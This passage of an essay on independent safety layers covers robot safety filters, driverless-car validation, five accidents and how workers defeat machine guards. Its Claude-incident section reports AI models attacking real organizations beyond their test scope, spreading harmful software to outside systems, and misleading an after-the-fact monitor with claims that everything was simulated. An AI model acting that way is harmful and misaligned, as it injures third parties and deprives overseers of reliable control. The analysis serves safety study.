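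*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system picks the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Yet with full motion, almost a third of the runs had a collision.

### Where the remaining collisions come from

*VLSA* traces the remaining collisions mainly to perception. The system may pick the wrong object, misjudge its position, or discard so many points as outliers that the ellipsoid is too small. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit something.

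Agarwal's experiments suggest that perception errors account for fewer collisions than this implies. On SafeLIBERO's static scenes, a gripper-only filter modeled on AEGIS had collisions in 31.3% of runs when it estimated the obstacle from camera images. With the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator, the rate fell to 21.9%, only about 30% lower. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced it to 14.4%.

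Several features of the filter and the benchmark could explain the rest. The filter doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move. The benchmark counts any run in which the obstacle shifts by more than a millimeter, which can happen without the robot touching it. When no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command. This is a poor default because it removes the protection when the filter has found no safe command.

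The corrections can also cause problems. AEGIS sometimes lifts the gripper to heights that rarely occur in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically and never return to its task. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found an extreme case in which the robot had to pick up an onion near some bottles. Without a filter, π0.5 completed the task in 81.3% of runs with almost no unwanted contact. With AEGIS, completion fell to 1.3% because the filter kept pushing the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until time ran out.

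### How much a filter shares with the policy

A filter is most valuable when errors in the policy do not affect it. AEGIS has its own perception models and uses none of the policy's internal calculations. However, it receives the same instruction as the policy, so a misleading instruction could affect both. RoboGuard avoids this by not giving the checker the user's request.

AEGIS also locates the obstacle only once, which is a problem if the obstacle moves. Agarwal's filter updates the obstacle's position about four times a second by following small patches of the camera image from frame to frame. It guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Agarwal tested it with a stationary hazard and five patterns of movement. On average, 65.6% of runs had a collision without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. In tests on a real robot, a small arm touched the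 hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal's filter needs nothing from the policy except its commands, so it can guard a different policy without retraining. But on the real arm, the policy and the filter used images from the same external camera and ran on the same laptop, so a smeared lens or a crash could disable both at once.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead get part of the filter's information from inside the policy. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input a calculation uses. Park and colleagues found that one head in π0.5 reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, the filter treats them all as obstacles. If no safe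 correction exists, it stops the arm.

Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can do it at every step, while the model that names the hazard in Agarwal's system takes more than a second. A separate model finds and tracks the objects. The table shows the share of runs with a collision, averaged over SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks. The comparison filter gets the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it.

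| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The large gain with moving obstacles may come mostly from the tracking, since the comparison filter did no tracking. Agarwal's results show that tracking can work without access to the policy's internals.

Because the filter relies on the policy's attention, it can also repeat the policy's mistakes. If a robot is sent to fetch a spoon and the policy mistakes a knife for the spoon, the attention head concentrates on the knife, and the filter removes the knife from its list of obstacles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's effectiveness depends on the quality of the policy. Retraining the policy could also change what the head responds to, as with the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers.

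The same signal may be more useful as an alarm. In 80 long runs, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the head concentrated on the correct target early in the run. A randomly chosen successful run scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. An overseer could pause the robot when the score is low, before it picks anything up.

FailBank, Cui and colleagues' method, goes further and removes the filter from the finished robot. During training runs in a simulator, a filter calculates corrections, but the robot carries out the policy's own commands. FailBank stores the useful corrections, along with successful actions that needed none, and trains a small addition to the network to imitate them. It accepts the new version only if its actions stay close enough to the original policy's on data held back from training.

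Cui and colleagues let the robot act on its own commands during data collection so that the policy would learn from its own problems instead of the filter's. When they applied the corrections during collection, 37 of 46 runs succeeded instead of 40, and the filter had caused most of the failures in the resulting data.

They compared the results on ten tasks with static obstacles. The contact cost counts unwanted contact that the policy caused.

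| Policy | Setup | Tasks completed | Contact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No filter | 66.0% | 47.8 |
| π0.5 | With AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 |
| π0.5 | After FailBank training, no filter | 74.5% | 30.8 |
| π0 | No filter | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| π0 | With AEGIS | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| π0 | After FailBank training, no filter | 54.4% | 8.1 |

The training reduced contact about 90% as much as AEGIS did with π0.5, and about 60% as much with π0, an earlier model. The robot completed more tasks after training with either model, whereas AEGIS lowered the completion rate. More training did not always help. On one task, success peaked after the second of five rounds and contact was lowest after the third.

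Like SafeVLA, FailBank reduces average harm but, once training ends, leaves no independent barrier between the policy's bad decisions and the motors. An operator could put the trained policy behind a filter again, and the filter should then have fewer commands to correct. Training teaches the policy to copy corrected actions and doesn't directly reward it for getting commands past the filter, so the policy has little incentive to evade one. But if the filter misses a hazard, a harmful action can enter the training data as a success that needed no correction.

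### Failures that no distance describes

A robot can avoid collisions and still spill a bag of candy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for failures that are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to write as an equation. The filter uses a learned world model, which compresses camera images into a set of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next latent state for any action.

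People first label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give negative values to failures. The filter then estimates a value V for each latent state:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}.

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over all actions the robot could take. V is negative if the failure has already happened or if no action can prevent it. So the states where V is not negative form a maximal safe set, defined using the world model instead of equations of motion. In one test, z had 544 variables, far too many for an exact calculation, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to approximate V.

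In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier recognized the fall at step 28. It was already too late to prevent the fall at step 14, so the filter switches to a safe action while V is still slightly positive. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

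For the candy test, the researchers recorded 1,300 movements of a real arm, 150 of which spilled candy from the bag. They then tested the filter on a policy that tended to lift the open bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15. It also corrected a person operating the arm by remote control, so it doesn't depend on the policy it guards. In the block task, however, the policy and the filter used the same world model, so one wrong prediction could cause errors in both.

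*AnySafe* (2025) extends the idea by letting an operator specify a forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is in use. It trains the filter by treating images from the world model's training data as possible failures.

Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed filter would only try to avoid failure within its own representation of the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can predict harmless outcomes in unfamiliar situations, so the filter may miss even kinds of failure it has learned to recognize. One remedy is to train several prediction models and treat their predictions as unreliable when they differ, but the models can also all make the same wrong prediction.

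Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. The world model had learned from ordinary ground, and the test included a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The prediction models continued to agree there, and the existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures how far each prediction was from what the camera showed a moment later:

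e = ‖z − ẑ‖,

where ẑ is the predicted state and z the state inferred from the new image. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction and acts on the lowest V in that region. When the car entered the slippery area, the errors grew, the region expanded, and the filter steered away in time.

The filter starts with the largest region and shrinks it as predictions prove accurate, so after a long run of accurate predictions the margin is small when the first surprise comes. If a robot reaches its first slippery patch at the top of a staircase, there may be only one bad prediction before it falls.

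### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its driving system end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its network pass learned vectors to each other, and training can adjust every part in response to an error at the output. But the network also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and elements of the road, so that other software can check its plans while the car is driving.

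Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system in the car that compares every proposed trajectory, the path the car intends to follow, with physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a backstop if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

Waymo calls this validation layer independent, but its own accounts leave some doubt. The layer is based on AI, so it can hardly meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. In the 2025 account, the part of the network that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If that part misses a pedestrian, the trajectory and the signals could both be wrong. Waymo does not say what other information the validation layer uses.

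NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's driving model, Alpamayo, was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out" (Axios, *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026). Alpamayo 2 Super still produces a trajectory that other software can inspect, along with a written explanation of its decision, which NVIDIA uses in safety validation. The explanation can help engineers find the cause of a failure, but like other written reasoning, it may not reflect what led to the decision.

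In the car, Alpamayo runs beside a conventional system that has its own perception and planning and that NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. The car uses either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. In TechInformed's *CES 2026*, Huang says that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them and returns to the simpler system when confidence is low.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, with a learned driver as the high-performance controller. The conventional system could detect a pedestrian that Alpamayo misses, so it is a more independent check than one that relies on Alpamayo's own perception. But the evaluator has to switch at the right time, and the slippery car example shows that a learned model can be confidently wrong. If both systems use the same sensors, a sensor fault could also cause errors in both. The first car with this software, the Mercedes-Benz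 CLA, offers assisted driving, so the human driver is a further safeguard.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the systems of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. A single steering command is harder to check than a trajectory, because it does not specify where the car will be in two seconds. These companies could still add a separate emergency brake, but it would need its own way of detecting obstacles. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so its cars have no lidar or radar to check the cameras against.

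Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, but it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor a company with its head start.

Regulators can test some requirements without knowing how the software works. For example, inspectors can test whether a car brakes for a dummy on a track even if its software has no obstacle list. NVIDIA says its inspection lab is accredited to assess compliance with UN vehicle regulations, including those for steering, braking and automated lane keeping. Unlike a check in the car, which runs on every trip, a track test covers only staged situations.

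### Whether the layers were only a convenience

One view is that the layers were always a convenience for engineers. Brooks built robots without a separate planning stage in the 1980s, and *Physical AI* notes that a robot's functions can share one model. Designed interfaces between layers also discard information. If a car is on fire beside the road, an obstacle list may show only a stationary vehicle and a free lane, although the right decision is to turn around. Waymo replaced many specialized models with a few large ones because the old collection became impossible to maintain.

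The opposing view is that verification needs explicit interfaces. A program cannot enforce "stay one meter from the child" unless it has the child's position. The robot filters support this view, since AEGIS and the filters by Agarwal and by Park and colleagues all rebuild the obstacle information that the VLA does not provide. Latent filters work without this information, but the assurance they offer is limited by the learned world model.

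The evidence suggests that checks need explicit information, but that the policy doesn't have to provide it. A single network can run from sensor to actuator while a second system locates obstacles for the filter. The second system requires extra resources, makes its own errors, and has to distinguish the object the robot should touch from those it should avoid. Reusing the policy's own list of objects takes fewer resources, but the policy's mistakes then affect the check too.

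A plan could show that a knife is meant for a toddler before the robot picks it up. A VLA provides no such plan, and a second perception system does not replace it. A checker must infer the purpose from only the instruction, the scene and half a second of movement. By the time the movement makes the purpose clear, the knife may already be close to the child.

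## Five accidents, layer by layer

Between 1985 and 2026, a radiation machine, a stock-trading program, an airliner, a test car and several language models caused serious harm while their safeguards were missing, switched off or too weak. Only the car and the language models used machine learning, but in all five cases a computer acted on the world with few independent checks on what it did.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

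The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then weakened and spread the X-rays. The target and filter sat on a turntable, and if the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam reached the patient at close to full strength.

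*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent such overdoses. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the strong beam meant for X-rays. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

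The error began at the decision layer, and the perception layer then hid it. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". Such pauses were routine and a single key resumed treatment, so the operator pressed it and the beam came on again. That day, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died from complications five months later. Another patient at the clinic received an overdose in April and died within three weeks.

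The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, it sometimes blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers three times a week when new students were learning to use it. A physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The independent circuits kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance. But the circuits also made a dangerous flaw look like an electrical fault, and AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, which didn't have them.

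Misplaced confidence weakened the human safeguards too. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch and said its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, relied on that figure when they dismissed an overdose as the cause of a patient's burns.

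In 1987, AECL added a separate sensor for the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse at an unsafe level. The circuit measures the radiation directly, so it would have limited the harm in Tyler whatever the operator typed. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety should not depend on software alone.

### A test car that delayed its own braking

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

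| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Switched to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Switched to "bicycle", predicted a collision and suppressed braking |
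| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the safety driver took the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as a stationary object even though she was walking steadily.

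The decision layer then added a one-second delay. When avoiding a collision called for unusually hard or sudden braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

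At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 meters per second and was about 22 meters from the pedestrian. If it had immediately braked at 7 meters per second squared, the system's own maximum, the impact speed would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 meters per second,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. Real brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the actual speed would have been somewhat higher.

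Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber deactivated both while its own system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving.

That left the safety driver, who was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. It also found that such distraction is a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works well. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

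Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognized the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision corrects the error that occurred in Tempe, but Volvo's braking system could also help with errors that Uber's engineers have not found.

### An airliner that kept pushing its nose down

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new program called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

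The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether this made the system vulnerable to a single sensor failure. By then, Boeing was giving MCAS more control over the stabilizer. The original design could move it by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if an acceleration sensor also gave a high reading. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it dropped that requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

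The limit also applied to each command separately. If the pilots corrected the movement with the electric switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the sensor still read high. Two full commands without a correction could bring the stabilizer close to its physical limit. A purchasing agent with a cap on each payment but none on the daily total has a similar gap.

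Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered it repeatedly. The first officer then took over and made weaker corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The day before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that turns the stabilizer, adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel and flew on to Jakarta. But they did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power, and the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

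On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15, according to the country's preliminary report (2019). The pilots cut the motor's power within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS command. Like a category 0 stop, this ended the motor's movement but left the stabilizer where it was, with the nose still trimmed down. At the aircraft's high speed, the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots appear to have restored the power to use the electric trim switches. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later the final MCAS command pushed the nose down.

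A more selective switch might have helped. On the previous generation of the 737, pilots could cut off automatic commands to the motor and still use their electric switches, but on the MAX, either of the two cutout switches disabled both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric switches.

Boeing had counted on the pilots to recognize and correct a malfunction within seconds. The House committee found that one of the company's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the outcome catastrophic. The crews in the accidents also had to deal with several other warnings, some of which came from the same faulty sensor.

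The redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The comparison would have prevented both accidents, even with the larger 2.5-degree limit on each stabilizer movement. A limit on the total movement would have made a false reading much easier to survive.

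### Four million trades from 212 orders

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated this function, so orders with that setting started the old code on that server.

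The old code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting the old code. The eighth server therefore didn't receive the information that an order was complete, although another part of Knight's system had it. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

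Knight had controls on orders before they reached its router, but the error happened inside the router. Knight had no adequate control after that point, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, so orders could reach the market without a suitable check. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is meant to prevent this failure.

The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second and eventually reached about $6.65 billion. An automatic cutoff at the limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately, though it might also have blocked legitimate ones.

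The staff had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up, but the monitoring program did not display the limits and lagged behind the trades.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped further losses, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so. Employees instead searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

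Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, according to an SEC press release (2013). The firm had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on test data. It changed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

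### Claude models that reached the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic was also running the models without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

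Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and no monitor was ready to end a run that went outside the test, so once the network boundary was gone, the only safeguard left was the models' own judgment.

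The models used that judgment differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded its target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers replayed the situation.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. The researchers later showed each result the model had received to separate copies of it, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly concluded this in only about 1% of its steps.

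So the evidence had reached the model, and the failure was in how the model used it. In one experiment, the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route.

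Reminders also lost their effect quickly. A message restating which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. An operator who relies on instructions to contain an agent for many hours would have to repeat them constantly.

Anthropic tested which of its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three. A classifier that examines each action before it runs would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like part of a normal test.

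Another monitor, which reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to the same conclusion. RoboGuard avoids a similar problem by not showing the user's request to the model that writes its rules.

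Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to shut it down. But Anthropic did not find the first three incidents until July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

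Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed network connection stops a model whether or not the model thinks its target is real. But the company does not think the lack of isolation fully explains the incidents. It trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found that version more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

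### What the accidents have in common

In all five accidents, the software had wrong information or made a wrong choice, and this led to harm because no independent control stopped the resulting action. The time available to stop it varied greatly.

| Accident | Time available | Control that could have acted in time | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | Less than a second | Hardware shutoff after one pulse | AECL had relied on software |
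| Tempe | 5.6 seconds | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had deactivated it |
| 737 MAX, flight 302 | Less than 4 minutes | Comparison of the two sensors | Boeing had used only one |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Automatic limit on positions | Knight had not connected it to the router |
| Claude tests | 10 to 34 hours per run | Closed network or live monitor | The network was open, and no monitor intervened |

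More time to intervene did not reliably help. No one could have interrupted the beam in Tyler. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but no procedure to follow, and the Claude models worked for hours without anyone stepping in. Where people were the last safeguard, they had misleading displays, too many alarms or long periods with nothing to do.

Most of the controls were missing for ordinary reasons. Duplicate hardware costs money, false alarms make a car unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, and classifiers interfere with a test of hacking ability. A control can also remain in place but lose its independence. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

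These cases are some evidence against the idea that checks close to the motors or tools fail mainly because they lack information about what an action means. The 737 MAX's cutout switches fit a related prediction, since they stopped the motor at a bad moment. But the other checks failed for other reasons: Volvo's brakes were switched off, Anthropic's network boundary was open, AECL had replaced the Therac-20's interlocks, and Knight's position limit could not stop an order.

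These five accidents can't show how often safeguards fail, because the list includes only cases where one did. A car that brakes in time for a pedestrian rarely leads to a long investigation. The accounts don't provide a failure rate either. Anthropic's first search found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, but Anthropic did not report how many of the other runs had an open connection and a reason to use it.

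Hindsight also makes missing controls look like obvious choices. The accident reports describe the harm a control might have prevented, but seldom cover how often it would have activated needlessly. Uber's one-second delay was a bad way to handle false alarms, but a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag could also cause collisions.

Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a programming error, but only the Therac-25, which lacked independent circuits, injured patients. The Lion Air aircraft landed safely after one flight with a faulty sensor and crashed on the next. The crew on the earlier flight used the cutout switches, but they also had an extra pilot with them, so it is harder to credit the switches alone.

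Even the explanation of an accident can change. AECL first blamed a switch for the overdose in Hamilton, which Leveson and Turner attribute to software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the test incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, the company said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Much of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software remains incomplete.

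The Therac-25 accidents are also unusual because they involved programming errors. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave out a situation or handle it wrongly. An independent interlock helps less in those cases if its designers worked from the same requirements.

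## Which layer is hardest to bypass, and whether layers add up

Which layer is hardest to bypass depends on the source of the bypass. The table rates a competently built safeguard at each layer against the four sources. "Strong" means harm rarely gets past the safeguard that way, and "weak" means it often does. The ratings are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Layer | Faults | Outsiders | People who run the system | The agent itself |
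|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fair: sensors can check each other, but dirt or weather can affect several at once | Weak: outsiders write the web pages an agent reads and can dazzle its cameras | Fair: the agent needs its sensors, so staff keep them on, but they may loosen an alarm threshold | Weak: an agent can do harm even when all its inputs are harmless |
| Decision | Weak: the error behind a bad choice can also keep a rule inside the policy from applying | Fair: jailbreaks defeat training, but a separate checker can stop most of them | Fair: staff can't easily remove what training put into the weights, but they can skip a plan check | Weak: training can teach an agent to pass a check without behaving better |
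| Actuation | Strong for fixed limits, fair for filters, which need correct data about the surroundings | Strong if no message can change the limit, weak if it is a setting within an intruder's reach | Weak when the limit gets in the way of work, because people then remove it | Fair: a separate limit holds, but harmful actions within it get through |
| Power | Strong: a simple switch has few parts, and a broken cable can trigger the stop | Strong for a circuit breaker, fair for accounts that staff manage online | Weak: someone has to notice the problem and decide to stop | Fair: a robot can't run without current, but a software agent's copies and scheduled jobs can continue |

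Simple physical limits and switches give the best protection against faults and outsiders, but not against the people who run the system. No layer gives strong protection against the agent itself, which is a good reason to combine several.

### Guards that workers defeat

Some of the best figures on how often workers defeat safeguards come from German factories. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of about 1,000 workplace-safety experts and a detailed investigation of about 200 machines. The experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, according to *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006). DGUV, the association of Germany's accident insurers, describes the 37% total as a share of machines, not devices,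 so it is unclear which the figure measures.

Workers often had practical reasons to defeat machine guards. The guards slowed the work, blocked their view of it, and made some machines' operating modes unusable. In many cases nobody punished workers for defeating the guards, and operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a new survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The earlier study's 37% was for metalworking companies, so the closer comparison is the new estimate for wood- and metalworking companies, which was 39.6%. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that the practice had become less common over the previous decade.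 The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, but they give little reason to think that stricter rules have solved the problem in metalworking.

How often workers defeat a safeguard seems to depend more on how much it gets in the way than on how solid it is. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices, which DGUV says people find less of a hindrance. Workers most often defeated safeguards during troubleshooting, setup and repair, when they need to watch the machine move.

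The same could happen with other agents. A person who has to approve every tool call may, under time pressure, approve everything or switch the requests off. Operators may be less likely to disable a safety filter that intervenes only when a robot is near people than a speed cap that slows every trip.

About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Companies that tolerated the practice had defeated safeguards on 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% in companies that did not, and their accident rate was twice as high. Heavy production pressure could explain both the tolerance and the accidents, so the tolerance may not have caused the accidents. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards.

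### Devices without software

Against outsiders, a physical device has an advantage that no program can match. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, promotes an approach called cyber-informed engineering, which limits the damage an intruder can do after getting in. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank the options in an order borrowed from workplace safety:

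1. Remove the digital function that makes the harm possible.
2. Replace it with a less dangerous one.
3. Add an engineered control, such as a manual override.
4. Write a policy or procedure.
5. Protect people or equipment from the consequences.

They add that an engineered control must not itself depend on a digital mechanism.

The relief valve on a distillation column meets this condition. A spring holds the valve's disc shut until the pressure in the column overcomes it, and the valve then opens and vents the contents to a safe place. *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column*, a blog post by the consulting firm Kenexis, argues that no virus can change the physical properties of a spring.

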